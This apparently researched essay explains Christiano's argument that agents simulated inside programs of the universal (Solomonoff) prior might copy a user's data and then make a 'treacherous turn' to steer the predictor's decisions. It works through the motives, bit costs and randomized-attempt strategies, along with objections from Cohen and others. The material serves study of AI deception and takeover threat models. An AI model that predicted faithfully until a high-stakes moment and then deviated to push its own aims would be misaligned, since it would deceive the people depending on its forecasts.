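# Why and how simulated agents might try to steer an outside predictor

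## Universal induction and the agents its programs may contain

Universal induction, or Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical theory of how to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. A predictor that follows the theory considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and averages their forecasts. No real computer can do this exactly, but researchers use the theory as an ideal to compare practical learning methods against.

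In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that the ideal has an odd weakness. Some short programs compute entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve inside them. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere may be using their universe's output as a forecast, and they could shape that output to influence the decisions of whoever relies on it. Nobody has observed this happening. The argument concerns a mathematical object, and it depends on claims about the lengths of programs and about what rational agents would choose.

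### The universal prior

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace universal induction to two maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Occam advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff's scheme keeps every theory that fits and gives simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter also argue that any problem of inductive inference can be framed as continuing a sequence, so universal induction only needs to deal with strings of bits.

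The construction starts from a universal Turing machine, a formal model of a computer that can run any program. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses a version that reads its program from left to right, prints as it goes and never erases what it has printed. The theory assumes that fair coin flips supply the program and that the observations are whatever the program prints. This assumption makes some futures far more likely than others, whereas if coin flips had produced the observations themselves, the past would carry no information about the future.

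A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), one factor of a half for each flip. The universal prior is the distribution over outputs that results. Its value for a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (The sum leaves out programs that merely tack extra bits onto one that already prints x.) Each additional bit halves a program's weight. *A Technical Introduction* proves that the same distribution arises in another way: draw a set of probabilistic laws at random, with simple laws more likely than complicated ones, and let those laws generate a history.

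Prediction is then a matter of conditioning on the data. After seeing x, the predictor discards every program whose output does not begin with x and leaves the proportions among the survivors as they were. The probability that a 1 comes next is

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 means x followed by a 1. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 may add up to less than one. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, rescales them so that they add up to one.

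Suppose that only two programs fit the record so far. Program A is 100 bits long and prints a 1 next, while program B is 110 bits long and prints a 0. The difference of 10 bits gives A 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of B, so the predictor puts the chance of a 1 at 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If a 0 appears instead, A is ruled out and B gets all the weight. But for as long as A and B print the same bits, the ratio stays at 1,024 to 1, however long the record is. So a program that first departs from the record at some late bit loses no weight before that bit arrives.

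Writers on the subject therefore measure advantages in bits. An explanation of the data that is n bits shorter than another has a lead of n bits and 2^n times the weight.

The theory guarantees a limit on the predictor's total surprise, measured as −log₂ M(x). Let q be the program that produces the data. Since q contributes a term to the sum, M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(q)) for any record x that q prints, so the total surprise never exceeds ℓ(q) bits, however long the record grows. *A Technical Introduction* stresses that the predictions converge on the truth even if an adversary picked the program that underlies the world. However, the bound does not limit when the surprise occurs. Being wrong with 99.9% confidence adds about 10 bits of surprise, so a true program of 5,000 bits leaves room for about 500 such mistakes. A user who stakes a great deal on a single forecast cannot tell from the bound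 whether that forecast is one of those mistakes.

### The reference machine and the price of computing time

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The universal machine that fixes the language is called the reference machine, and each choice of machine gives its own universal prior, but these priors are related. If an interpreter for a second machine takes c bits on the first, any program for the second machine also runs on the first with c extra bits, so its weight falls by a factor of at most 2^c. Xu remarks that this factor can still be large. For example, a 100-byte interpreter allows a factor of 2^800.

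Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, counts this relativity among the theory's well-known problems and gives the standard reply that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) strengthens the objection by proving that, on any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each hypothesis some weight is a simplicity prior for some code, to within a factor of two. Long-run convergence is also little help to a user who has to act on the next bit. Agents inside a simulated universe could exploit the relativity by concentrating on users whose language describes that universe briefly, since a universe that takes many pages to describe in one language may take a line in another.

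Xu invents a small programming language to show how the shortest program for a task can take a roundabout path. The language is Python, except that the programmer must type each letter or digit outside a quoted string ten times in a row. Python has a command, exec, that runs a quoted string as code, so the programmer can type the four letters of exec ten times each and then put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. A 500-letter program then takes about 540 characters instead of 5,000. Nearly every shortest program would use exec, and if the language had some security feature that plain Python lacks, nearly every shortest program would escape it. Xu suggests that a simulated universe with agents in it could be a similar detour.

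The weight M gives a program depends only on the program's length, not on its running time. An instruction to run for 10^(10^100) steps fits in a dozen characters, whereas a typical hundred-digit number takes about 330 bits to write down, so the longer computation can be the simpler one. A program of a few hundred bits may therefore compute a universe for far longer than the age of our own, long enough for life to evolve, spread, study the laws that govern it and consider who might be reading the program's output. Theorists have also considered priors that penalise slow programs, but Christiano's original argument concerns the prior without that penalty.

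### How short a universe with agents might be

Xu estimates the length of the shortest such program, using Conway's Game of Life as a model of a simple universe. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, with a fixed rule that determines each cell's next state based on its number of live neighbours. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in various languages. Xu uses the smallest, reasoning that the agents can target the reference machines on which their universe has a short program. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life might fit in a square of 8 by 8 cells, which is 64 bits or 8 bytes. A rule for reading the output, such as reading one particular cell at a large, easily specified interval, might take 2 more bytes. The total is about 16 bytes, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000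 bytes.

This is a guess, as Xu acknowledges. Its weakest step is the starting pattern. Xu supports it by noting that endless growth in the Game of Life requires only 10 cells, and that a 12-cell pattern copies itself in HighLife, a close relative of the game. Neither pattern does anything that resembles planning, and nobody knows how far either is from an organism that does. The range of 10 to 1,000 bytes is also much wider than it looks. It equals 80 to 8,000 bits, so a universe at the short end has 2^7,920 times the weight of one at the long end.

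Xu considers even the long end short compared with the data. By the time anyone uses the universal prior for an important decision, the data will reflect many facts, including that the universe has observers, that they invented this kind of induction, that they chose this reference machine, and that the decision is important. Xu estimates that these facts amount to a megabyte or more, but concedes that the reasoning may be backwards. The comparison favors the agents too much. They have to compete with the shortest ordinary explanation of the data, which could be far shorter than a megabyte, just as a short program can produce a million digits of pi.

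### The intended model

That ordinary explanation is the intended model, the program that produces the data for the reason the user has in mind. If the data are bits from a camera, this program would compute the user's universe and read off what that camera records.

Xu compares several candidates for such a program when the task is to predict what a certain person types next. The program could simulate the person and the immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. Since run time doesn't count against a program, the last of these may well be the shortest, because the initial state of the universe is probably much simpler than the state of the Earth at any given moment. However, a program that simulates the universe also needs instructions for locating one keyboard in it, which a program that simulates only a room hardly needs.

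The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and an age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds, so picking out one cubic metre at one particular second takes roughly 330 bits. That is already more than twice Xu's 16 bytes (128 bits) for a universe with agents. The program must then find the sensor within that cubic metre, follow it as the planet turns and travels, and translate the electric charge in its pixels into zeros and ones in the right order. It has to spell out all of these steps because the laws of physics don't mark out a camera as a special object. Nobody has a serious estimate of the total number of bits required.

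Agents in some other universe face a different task. They too depend on an output channel, the rule by which a program turns the state of the universe it computes into output bits. But they can go to wherever a simple rule would look and arrange matter there as they please, whereas the person who built the camera gave no thought to how easily a program could find it. Against this, the agents have to reproduce the user's data exactly, and out of all the data streams in all the universes they might imitate, they have to have picked this one. A choice that agents make with probability r adds log₂(1/r) bits to their description, about 10 bits for one chance in a thousand. Their lead over the intended model is therefore

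lead = (user's universe + camera and reading rule) − (agents' universe + output channel + agents' choices),

with every term in bits. The dispute over Christiano's argument is to a large extent a dispute over whether this quantity is positive. None of the terms is known to within a hundred bits, and an error of ten changes the odds a thousandfold.

### A civilisation with two programs

Suppose, as a running example, that a civilisation has written two large programs, P and Q, and can run only one of them. It has appointed a committee to study both in a sealed room for a year and then press a key: 0 for P, 1 for Q. A sensor records everything in the room, including the keystroke. Rather than wait, the civilisation feeds the sensor's record up to today into a predictor based on the universal prior, uses it to predict which key the committee will press, and runs the corresponding program. The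 set-up borrows from *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, where people use a predictor to learn in advance what somebody will say after a year's thought. The choice between programs comes from Xu, who observes that beings in another universe would have an obvious interest in it, because a program that suited them could bring their values, or the beings themselves, into a world they could not otherwise enter.

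Suppose that the committee would choose P, but Q suits the inhabitants of some simple universe elsewhere. The intended model prints the sensor record and then a 0, while the inhabitants make their output channel carry the same record and then a 1. If these two explanations hold nearly all the weight, the prediction depends on which is ahead and by how much. If the inhabitants are ahead by 10 bits, their explanation has about 1,000 times the weight, so the predictor announces a 1 with 99.9% confidence and the civilisation runs Q. If the intended model is ahead by 10 bits, the predictor gives a 1 only about a one in a thousand chance, despite the inhabitants' effort.

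Below, "the user" means the civilisation. "Simulated agents" are beings with goals who arise inside a universe that some program computes. The literature calls them "consequentialists", a term unrelated here to the moral theory of consequentialism. "Manipulators" are simulated agents who try to influence a predictor.

### Christiano's argument

nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, dates the blog post in which Christiano set out the argument to 2016. A related idea is older. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others edited and last updated in March 2016, before the post appeared, describes a remote superintelligence that runs many copies of somebody's AI. The AI cannot tell that it is not one of the copies, so the likeliest account of its own sense data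 becomes one that the remote mind controls. The mechanism there is the number of copies, where Christiano's is the brevity of programs. The page credits Christiano with noticing the danger and Rolf Nelson with a less general suggestion before that. A reply beneath it, evidently Christiano's own, says that the issue was clear to many people earlier still. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate on the forum LessWrong, lists a clarification by Vlad Mikulik from 2018 and Xu's longer treatment from 2020. Xu disclaims originality and describes the contribution as filling out arguments and constructing examples, so the later expositions should not count as independent support for the conclusion. The disagreement has gone on since then. nostalgebraist objects that the prior is uncomputable and that simulated agents could therefore never simulate anyone who uses it, while Wyeth (2025), in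 *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, reports having come part of the way over from the sceptical side.

Laid out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Agents arise in short programs. Some programs of modest length compute universes in which beings with goals evolve and come to control much of what happens.
2. Some of these agents want to influence predictors, because predictors guide decisions in universes they care about and have no other means of reaching.
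3. Their choices make a difference. What they decide to do changes what the user's predictor says, although no signal passes from their universe to the user's.
4. They can reach an output channel. They can guess where a short program would read their universe, and they can control what it finds there.
5. They can identify predictions that matter. They know enough about other universes to imitate the data behind important decisions and ignore the rest, which raises their weight on exactly those decisions (the literature calls this gain the anthropic update).
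6. They can choose the moment to deviate. They predict accurately until a bit arrives that is worth corrupting, and corrupt it, a pattern known as a treacherous turn.

If all six hold and the resulting lead is positive, then when the civilisation asks about P and Q, most of the weight is on programs whose inhabitants have a stake in the answer.

Most of the premises can be partly true, which reduces the manipulators' lead in description length without necessarily eliminating it. If one civilisation in a thousand takes an interest in predictors, the second premise reduces the lead by about 10 bits, so a lead of 50 bits would still be 40. The third premise must be at least partly true. If a decision inside a simulated universe has no bearing at all on what the user's predictor outputs, rational agents have no reason to try to manipulate it, however large their lead.

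Xu calls the argument closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all universes, because it needs only one universe that is simple enough and has inhabitants who care. Pointing to civilisations that would have better things to do is therefore a weak reply. However, the universe's description must be short enough to outweigh the intended model even after adding the length needed to specify every choice its inhabitants make along the way. Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes is much too wide to establish that for any particular user.

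## Why simulated agents would want to steer a predictor, and what it would cost them

Christiano's second premise is that some simulated agents want to influence predictors. This is easy to grant in general, since a civilisation that lasts long enough will probably want many odd things. But the agents' motives matter, because agents with different motives may print different bits. In the example of the two programs, only agents who want to change what the civilisation does have a reason to print a 1. Agents who are interested in the predictor but don't want such a change will print the committee's true choice, a 0, which makes the forecast more accurate.

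### Caring about what happens elsewhere

The simplest motive is concern for other universes. Christiano imagines agents who value flourishing lives and see the predictor as a way to create more such lives in a universe they can't otherwise affect. If they expect Q to fill the user's universe with happy people and P to leave it mostly empty, they have a reason to print a 1.

A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* did not care much about other universes and asked why anyone inside the prior would. Someone replied by asking whether the commenter wouldn't want to fill another universe with happy people, given the chance. The commenter agreed that distance is no reason to care less about somebody, but doubted that this was a good way to help. A donor who buys malaria nets for people on another continent knows roughly what the nets will do, but influencing a universal prior is a very indirect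 way to help a universe the helper knows almost nothing about, so even an altruist would give it low priority.

Xu replies that an indirect route is different from a direct one only if it has a different expected value. Other universes are not high on Xu's list of priorities either, but they are on it, and Xu expects beings who control most of their universe to eventually get to most of their priorities.

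This reply works best for a civilisation whose wants at home can eventually be satisfied. A civilisation that wants as many happy people as possible can always use more resources at home, so it has to compare what they would achieve there with what the project might achieve. Suppose that the project takes a millionth of its resources and that the user's universe is as large as its own. The project is then worthwhile only if it has more than a one in a million chance of turning the user's universe to the civilisation's purposes. Nobody in the debate has estimated that chance. The reader's complaint about missing information amounts to a claim that it is very small, while Xu needs it to be large enough to justify the project for only some civilisations.

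Altruistic agents corrupt the forecast only where they disagree with the user about what is good, since agents who share the committee's values would want P and would print a 0. Another commenter counts even this influence in the prior's favour, because if questions of value have right answers, a method that draws on the values of many civilisations might help the user find them. The writer of a reply, apparently Xu, accepts that a moral realist, someone who believes that such answers exist independently of anyone's attitudes, could see it that way. But the prior favours universes with short programs, and there is no obvious link between the length of a universe's program and the moral judgement of the agents who evolve in it.

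### Resources, and a way in

Xu puts more emphasis on resources. Agents with very different goals tend to want resources because they help with nearly any goal, a tendency usually called instrumental convergence. A user who lets a predictor decide which program to write next is offering a great deal to agents who can steer it. If the civilisation in the example asked the predictor for the whole text of a program, instead of a choice between P and Q, the inhabitants of another universe could write a program that carries out their wishes or one that recreates them.

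However, instrumental convergence applies only partly here. Resources are normally useful because their owner can apply them to whatever the owner wants, but nothing in the user's universe can travel back to the agents' own. Agents whose goals concern only their own universe therefore gain nothing if the civilisation runs Q, however much of the user's universe Q takes over. Only agents who value something beyond their own universe, such as the spread of their values or the existence of copies of themselves, have a reason to seek resources there. The reader who did not care about other universes suggested one exception. If the user is somehow running the agents' universe, influencing the user also gives the agents influence over their own universe.

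A sceptical commenter under Xu's post doubts that getting in would be worth much even to agents who do care. The commenter argues that a universe with much weight has a very short program, so the most its inhabitants could achieve is to bring some type of life that might evolve there into the user's universe. The commenter compares this to humans spending a billion years tricking God into recreating slime moulds after humanity had died out. Intelligent beings identify with the traits that set them apart from their neighbours, and the commenter holds that none of those traits can be implicit in a short program. The commenter also expects the inhabitants to spend most of their effort opposing one another, which makes an intergalactic war over which string to output the more likely result.

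The reply, which again reads as Xu's, argues that the agents don't have to believe they live in a simulation, only that their universe is computable. It adds that they can care about what happens after their deaths, and that they have to work out what to output only once, for a benefit that could be enormous. It also argues that war is unlikely, because weight falls exponentially with program length and because rivals can reach agreements. However, the point about weight concerns rivals in different universes, and the commenter was describing a conflict between neighbours in the same universe.

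The slime-mould comparison is also flawed, because a short program can determine a detailed outcome. In a universe without chance, a few hundred bits of laws and starting conditions determine the whole history, including every inhabitant's opinions, and whoever is in charge when the message is sent can put anything in it. The quarrels are a better objection, because a civilisation whose factions want the user to do different things must compromise to send a coherent message. If one such civilisation in thirty manages this, the quarrels reduce the probability of a coherent message by a factor of thirty, or about 5 bits.

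Xu also speculates that influence could compound, since agents who take over one universe could use it to influence predictors in others. Xu doesn't know whether this effect would be strong or negligible. The prior penalises length exponentially, so the extra universes may add little to the weight the agents already have.

### Living in someone else's imagination

About five years after his original post, Christiano retold the argument as a story from the agents' point of view, and warned that it was not especially realistic. A civilisation has spread through its universe and worked out all of its physics. It discovers that a Turing machine with only 22 states could generate everything it sees. (The complete rules for such a machine take at most about 290 bits in the textbook design, which has one tape and two symbols.) The civilisation has also simulated enormous numbers of other civilisations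 and knows which languages they use to define universal priors. Perhaps one in a million of those civilisations uses Turing machines or something equivalent.

The inhabitants think Turing machines are an artefact of how computer science tends to develop, so it surprises them that such a short Turing machine program can describe their physics. There would be no particular reason to expect this of a universe that existed independently. But a universe that mattered mainly as a term in somebody's universal prior probably would have a short program, because short programs get most of the weight in that prior. The discovery isn't proof, but it leads them to suspect that they live chiefly in the imagination of someone who is thinking about universal induction, in a world more important than theirs. They would have wondered about this anyway, but now they are willing to devote a tiny fraction of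 their resources to getting out.

The strength of this clue depends on how many languages the inhabitants tried. Every universe has a short description in some language, if only one designed to describe it, and this civilisation has studied a vast number of languages. If each of a million languages had one chance in a million of giving a description as short as this, one success would be no surprise.

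In the example, inhabitants with this motive have the same goal as those who want resources, which is a program Q that lets them or their successors into the user's universe. The attempt also seems a smaller sacrifice to agents who suspect that their own universe is only a thought in someone else's mind, because they have less reason to conserve its resources. But they have to believe that somebody is probably imagining them and that being imagined makes their world less important, which is a contestable philosophical claim. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher whose long response to the original post prompted Christiano's story, does not think it likely that somebody is imagining us. He mainly expects that nothing reads our universe's output and that we exist for some other reason.

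### Wanting the simulation to continue

Cohen argues that a similar suspicion would lead most people to behave very differently. Suppose the inhabitants of a universe believe that somebody is running a great many universes on a computer, comparing each one's output with real data and stopping any that outputs a wrong bit. Their continued existence is then evidence that their output has been correct so far. Even if one inhabitant in a thousand is eccentric enough to want to influence outsiders, the other 999 can still support staying alive. Outputting a false bit at the crucial moment would end their world for an uncertain effect on someone else's. Cohen calls this suicide and expects much broader support for keeping the simulation running than for deviating. In the example, a civilisation that followed the majority would print a 0 and keep matching the sensor for as long as it could.

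Cohen guesses that in 31 of every 32 cases where a civilisation tries to influence its output, the aim is survival. Specifying the remaining case, a civilisation that would deviate, therefore adds log₂ 32 = 5 bits to the manipulators' description.

Accurate imitators could change the forecast more than one might expect, because they compete with manipulators for weight. Suppose these two kinds of agent hold all the weight and reproduce the sensor record equally well. If only one in 32 agents wants to deviate, the predictor assigns a probability of 1/32, or about 3%, to a 1, and the civilisation runs P. However far the agents as a group are ahead of the intended model, the probability of a 1 cannot exceed the manipulators' share of the total weight on programs that fit the record, which include the accurate imitators' programs.

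Christiano answers that nobody is running these universes. His argument concerns the universal prior itself, an infinite sum that no computer evaluates. The user only reasons about the prior's features and imagines the inhabitants' universe, so there is no machine to switch off. If the corresponding program prints a false bit, the user stops giving it weight, but the program still defines the same universe with the same future. The inhabitants therefore don't need to print a 0 to survive.

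He also rejects the idea that they can match the data by carrying on as usual. In his story the output channel has not yet emitted anything, so the inhabitants can't infer anything about its past accuracy from the fact that they exist. A channel they left alone would also be very unlikely to output the record of a committee room in another universe. Only agents who deliberately imitate the record can compete with the manipulators, so Cohen's cautious majority adds weight to the 0 only if it also does the laborious work of imitation.

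For the exact prior, Christiano's answer seems right. It is weaker for agents who are unsure of their situation, since they cannot observe whether someone is running their universe or only thinking about it. An agent that gives even a 1% chance to being run has to weigh a 1% risk of ending its world against whatever it hopes to gain in the user's world. Christiano would call this fear a mistake, but if most of a civilisation shared it, it would deter them as much as a well-founded fear would.

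### Predicting for its own sake, and acting from confusion

Some decisions are too trivial for anyone in another universe to want to change. Xu argues that agents might come to dominate forecasts about these decisions too, because the programs that do best at a task are disproportionately likely to contain agents who want to do well at it. Many agents want to be accurate about important decisions to gain influence later, but there may also be agents who simply like to predict, even when the decision is trivial. They can concentrate on users whose language describes the agents' universe briefly.

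Faced with P and Q, agents of this kind would normally print a 0. Xu is unsure that they would always be harmless, because they might want to make the user's universe more predictable. If Q would make that universe uniform, they might give up one correct forecast to get endless easy ones. Xu also warns that guesses about what simulated agents want are especially prone to error. Agents who care about their own record would not want to give up a correct forecast this way, because once the user learns that a forecast was false, the program that made it loses all its weight and its later forecasts in that data stream have no effect.

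Christiano suspected in the original post that some agents would always predict honestly, though he expected most to have an agenda. He gave no figure for either group. Because the two groups compete for the same weight, their ratio matters as much to the forecast as any quantity in the dispute about program lengths.

Agents might also act out of confusion. Christiano remarks that the places where a simple rule would read their universe might take on a kind of spiritual significance. Cohen thinks rational inhabitants would have no idea how their universe is read, but he allows that some might superstitiously believe that a place is special and happen to be right. The sceptic who brought up slime moulds suggests that a civilisation might get more satisfaction from sending God an insult than from shifting somebody's probabilities.

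Confusion helps Christiano's case because even if the other motives all rested on mistakes, some agents might still make those mistakes and act on them. But the confusion has to be very selective. To get Q run, the agents must know the user's language, reproduce the sensor record without an error and recognise the decision when it comes, while being wrong only about whether any of this is worth doing. Superstition can also work against the project because, as Cohen notes, people may have other wishes for a place they hold sacred and may not let engineers take it over.

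### What it costs to try rarely

The premise still has force if only a small fraction of civilisations act on one of these motives. If one in a thousand does, describing the manipulators takes only about 10 more bits, and if one in a hundred does, about 7. Christiano argues that we can find a lower limit for such probabilities by looking at our own civilisation. We can't easily predict what it will do over the next billion years, but if it has a plausible motive for a project, the chance that it will carry the project out is not negligible. He regards 10 bits as significant but not a great obstacle, and thinks the true number is lower.

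Cohen accepts the arithmetic but objects to treating 10 bits as small. They are small compared with the full description of a world like ours, but the forecast depends on the difference in length between two descriptions, which may also be small. If the manipulators would lead by 15 bits without these 10, adding them leaves a lead of 5, and the predictor still gives Q a probability of about 97%. If they would lead by 8, they end up 2 bits behind, and the predictor gives Q 20%.

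Cohen's own estimates are less generous. He assigns 15 bits to a civilisation's decision to imitate the data behind important predictions, and 5 bits to its decision to deviate once it has gained weight, which is where his 31 in 32 comes from. The total of 20 bits corresponds to about one civilisation in a million. He gives a range of 8 to 35 bits for the first estimate and 1 to 12 for the second, and sees only an even chance that an estimate would still fall within its range after an hour's careful thought.

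Christiano finds one in a million surprisingly low, though not indefensible, and says that the right figure depends on how many resources the influence takes. He also questions treating imitation and deviation as two decisions, because a civilisation that wanted to influence predictors would presumably plan them together. Whether to count the 5 bits separately depends on how many civilisations imitate data merely to stay alive. If few do, then most of those that imitate data already intend to deviate.

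### Whether agents would gamble on it

A civilisation might also deliberately keep the probability of an attempt low. In Christiano's story, the civilisation considers making the attempt with a probability of 1% and otherwise spending all its resources on other things. This would cut the resources it expects to spend on the attempt by a factor of a hundred and add only 7 bits to its description. Christiano doubts that the civilisation would give up even those 7 bits, but he offers the plan to show how few resources an attempt could take.

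Such a plan needs a source of chance. In the theory, the reference machine reads random coin flips, and a program can pass some of them on to the universe it computes. If the inhabitants go ahead only when a physical lottery with a 1-in-100 chance comes up, the versions of their history in which they go ahead have a hundredth of the total weight.

Cohen objects that rational agents do not behave like this. He describes a gambler with two slot machines, one of which pays 0.9 for certain while the other pays 0 or 1 with equal chances. A sensible gambler always chooses the first machine and gets 0.9. One who tossed a coin to decide whether to believe that the second machine pays 1 would choose it half the time and average 0.7. Thompson sampling, a well-known method, does draw a hypothesis at random and act as if it were true. But Cohen points out that it helps only when experience will eventually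 settle the question, and the inhabitants never learn whether their message got through.

Cohen makes the same point about divided goals. Suppose an agent's values are a weighted sum, U = c₁U₁ + c₂U₂, where U₁ represents influence over other universes and has 1% of the weight. That doesn't imply that, 1% of the time, the agent will act as if it cared only about U₁. A parent who cares a little about stamps and a lot about their children doesn't spend the rent on stamps one evening in a hundred. He suspects that Christiano's story overrides reasonable behaviour in this way at step after step, using a few bits each time, until the agents' rationality explains almost nothing about what they do.

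His simplest example is a pair of shoes that costs $100, more than he is willing to pay. He could buy them with a probability of 1%, for an expected price of $1, but then he would get the shoes only one time in a hundred. The gamble reduces the expected cost and the expected benefit by the same factor, so the purchase is still not worth making.

Christiano replies that influence does not shrink in proportion to weight. If the manipulators have 1,000 times the weight of the intended model, the predictor gives their bit 99.9%. If they act only half the time, they have 500 times its weight, and the predictor still gives their bit 99.8%. In general, if R is their weight relative to everything that prints a 0 when they are certain to act, and they act with probability r, the predictor gives a 1 the probability

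Rr / (Rr + 1).

For R = 1,000 this comes to:

| Probability that the agents act | Weight relative to everything that prints a 0 | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1/2 | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1/10 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1/100 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
| 1/10,000 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |

By acting one time in a hundred, the agents save 99% of the cost and lose 9 percentage points of influence.

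The shoes show how much this matters. Suppose the prize is worth $50 to the agents and a full attempt costs $100. If they always try, they lose about $50. Let B be the value of the prize and C the cost of an attempt, and suppose that the user runs Q with whatever probability the predictor gives it. The agents' expected profit is then BRr/(Rr + 1) − Cr, which is greatest when

r = (√(BR/C) − 1) / R.

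With these figures, r is about 2%. On average, the agents spend about $2 and gain influence worth about $48. If the user follows the likelier bit, the agents need to act only slightly more often than one time in a thousand.

Cohen finds it hard to see how tossing a coin between two policies could be worth more than both of them. Normally it can't, because the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its outcomes. It can here because the user responds to a forecast that reflects the probability of everything the agents might do, not to the result of one toss. In the 99 cases out of 100 where the agents stay at home and use no resources, they still benefit from the hundredth case's effect on the forecast. Christiano says that this works only if the user can take the agents' policy into account, for instance because the agents committed to it early or because it is predictable. If their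 policy doesn't affect what the user believes, neither gambling nor acting with certainty helps them.

The formula also shows that Cohen's comparison to shoes is fair when R is far below 1. The probability of a 1 is then almost exactly Rr, so halving r halves the influence. Agents in that position gain nothing by gambling, and they have a reason to act only if the prize is worth more than C/R. If R is one in a thousand, the prize must be worth more than a thousand times the cost. Rare attempts therefore keep the cost of manipulation low for agents who already have a large lead, but they don't give agents that lead.

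Christiano concludes that anyone who grants the manipulators a lead of n bits and still expects the intended model to win has to argue that the manipulators would act with a probability below 2^(−n). He makes exceptions for cases where other manipulators are competing for the same prediction, or where some third explanation outweighs the intended model. Honest imitators of the kind that Cohen expects would be such an explanation. They belong among the programs that print a 0, and if they are numerous, R may be small even when the intended model is far behind.

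### The cost of studying other civilisations

Description length counts against the agents only in the user's calculation. Steering a predictor would also use the agents' own resources, chiefly computing time. Xu points out that the prior ignores how long a program runs, but the agents inside the program cannot. They would have to simulate other universes to learn who uses predictors and how, and they could instead use the same computers for things they value directly, such as running happy simulated copies of themselves. A commenter under Xu's post argues that the direct use is nearly always better, and that any civilisation able to interfere with a universal prior has better options by then.

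To steer a predictor, the agents need to find universes they care about, locate the predictors in them, and work out which decisions matter and what data come before those decisions. They may also have to simulate their own universe to learn where a short program would read it. In Christiano's story, a civilisation spends a billion billion years on the problem and still regards this as a tiny fraction of its energies.

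Xu answers that the effort required is an empirical question, and that most of it is relatively fixed. Once agents understand how civilisations come to use predictors, they can apply that knowledge to many universes, so each one takes less effort. Some universes also have far more computing power than others, and their inhabitants might find it easy to simulate simpler ones. Xu claims only that such universes exist, so a few with a lot of computing power are enough, provided that their programs are short.

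However, spreading the effort of the study over more users adds bits to the agents' description. If they divide their imitations evenly among a million data streams, only one in a million matches any particular user's stream, which adds about 20 bits to their description for that user. Agents who concentrate on a single stream avoid those 20 bits, but then their influence over one user has to justify the whole study. As the number of targets grows, both the effort per user and the agents' weight on each user fall, so a civilisation has to find a number at which both are acceptable.

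Some of the work may not be a fixed cost at all. Xu concedes that a user's data may depend on precise historical detail. The record of the committee room contains faces, handwriting and the weather outside the door, and general knowledge about civilisations does not supply them. If reproducing such a record takes an exact simulation of the user's history, the agents have to pay for a new simulation for each user with a different past. (*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the separate doubt that they could not simulate a user of the exact prior at any price.)

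Whether the effort is worthwhile also depends on how many civilisations use the universal prior. Xu notes that if humanity decides the prior is too dangerous to rely on, civilisations elsewhere may reason the same way. If all of them refrained from using it, there would be no decisions to influence and no reason to carry out the study. The prior would still have users if some civilisations never noticed the danger or could not coordinate to avoid it. It could also have users in a universe with so much computing power that its inhabitants begin making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone discovers the idea.

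## Whether a choice inside a simulated universe can change the prediction

Even an attempt that uses few resources is wasted if it cannot change the forecast, and there is a simple reason to think it cannot. The universal prior is a fixed mathematical object. Once someone has chosen a reference machine, M(x) has a definite value for every string x, just as pi has a definite thousandth digit. No signal leaves the agents' universe, and nothing they do can change these values.

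However, the agents' decision helps determine the number. M(x1) is a sum over the programs whose output begins with x1. If a program computes a universe whose inhabitants control the output channel, whether it belongs in that sum depends on what they decide to print. Similarly, a chess program's move in a given position follows mathematically from its code, yet the program makes that move because it searched through the alternatives and rated this one highest.

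The same decision also occurs in many programs at once. Christiano points out that agents don't live in one particular program, because many programs compute the same universe and differ only in how they read it. Suppose that 1,000 programs of 120 bits each compute a civilisation and read it at places the civilisation controls. They all contain the same people with the same evidence, and therefore the same decision. If these people decide to print the sensor record followed by a 1, all 1,000 programs contribute to M(x1), and together they weigh about as much as one program of 110 bits. Cohen notes that the inhabitants can get the same answer by supposing that they live in just one of the programs, weighing the candidates by the prior, and asking how likely "their" program is to print a given string.

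This kind of difference is called acausal influence. It is hard to reason about because a program without random input can do only one thing. If the agents print a 1, it is mathematically impossible for them to print a 0, yet a theory of rational choice has to say how the agents should take that alternative into account. Philosophers were arguing about a similar question decades before Christiano's post.

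### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A reliable predictor, often called Omega, offers you two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that you would take both. Omega has already filled the boxes and left.

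Under causal decision theory, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out formally in 1978, you judge an act by what it will cause. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, so you should take both. Under evidential decision theory, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work in the 1960s, you judge an act by what you would expect if you learned that you had done it. If Omega is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so you should take one.

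Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, also recommends taking one box, because your choice is the output of a decision procedure and Omega predicted you by working out what that same procedure would do. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is similar. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before it takes in any evidence, and then follows it. It would leave the $1,000 behind even if both boxes were transparent and it could see the million, whereas an evidential agent would then take both.

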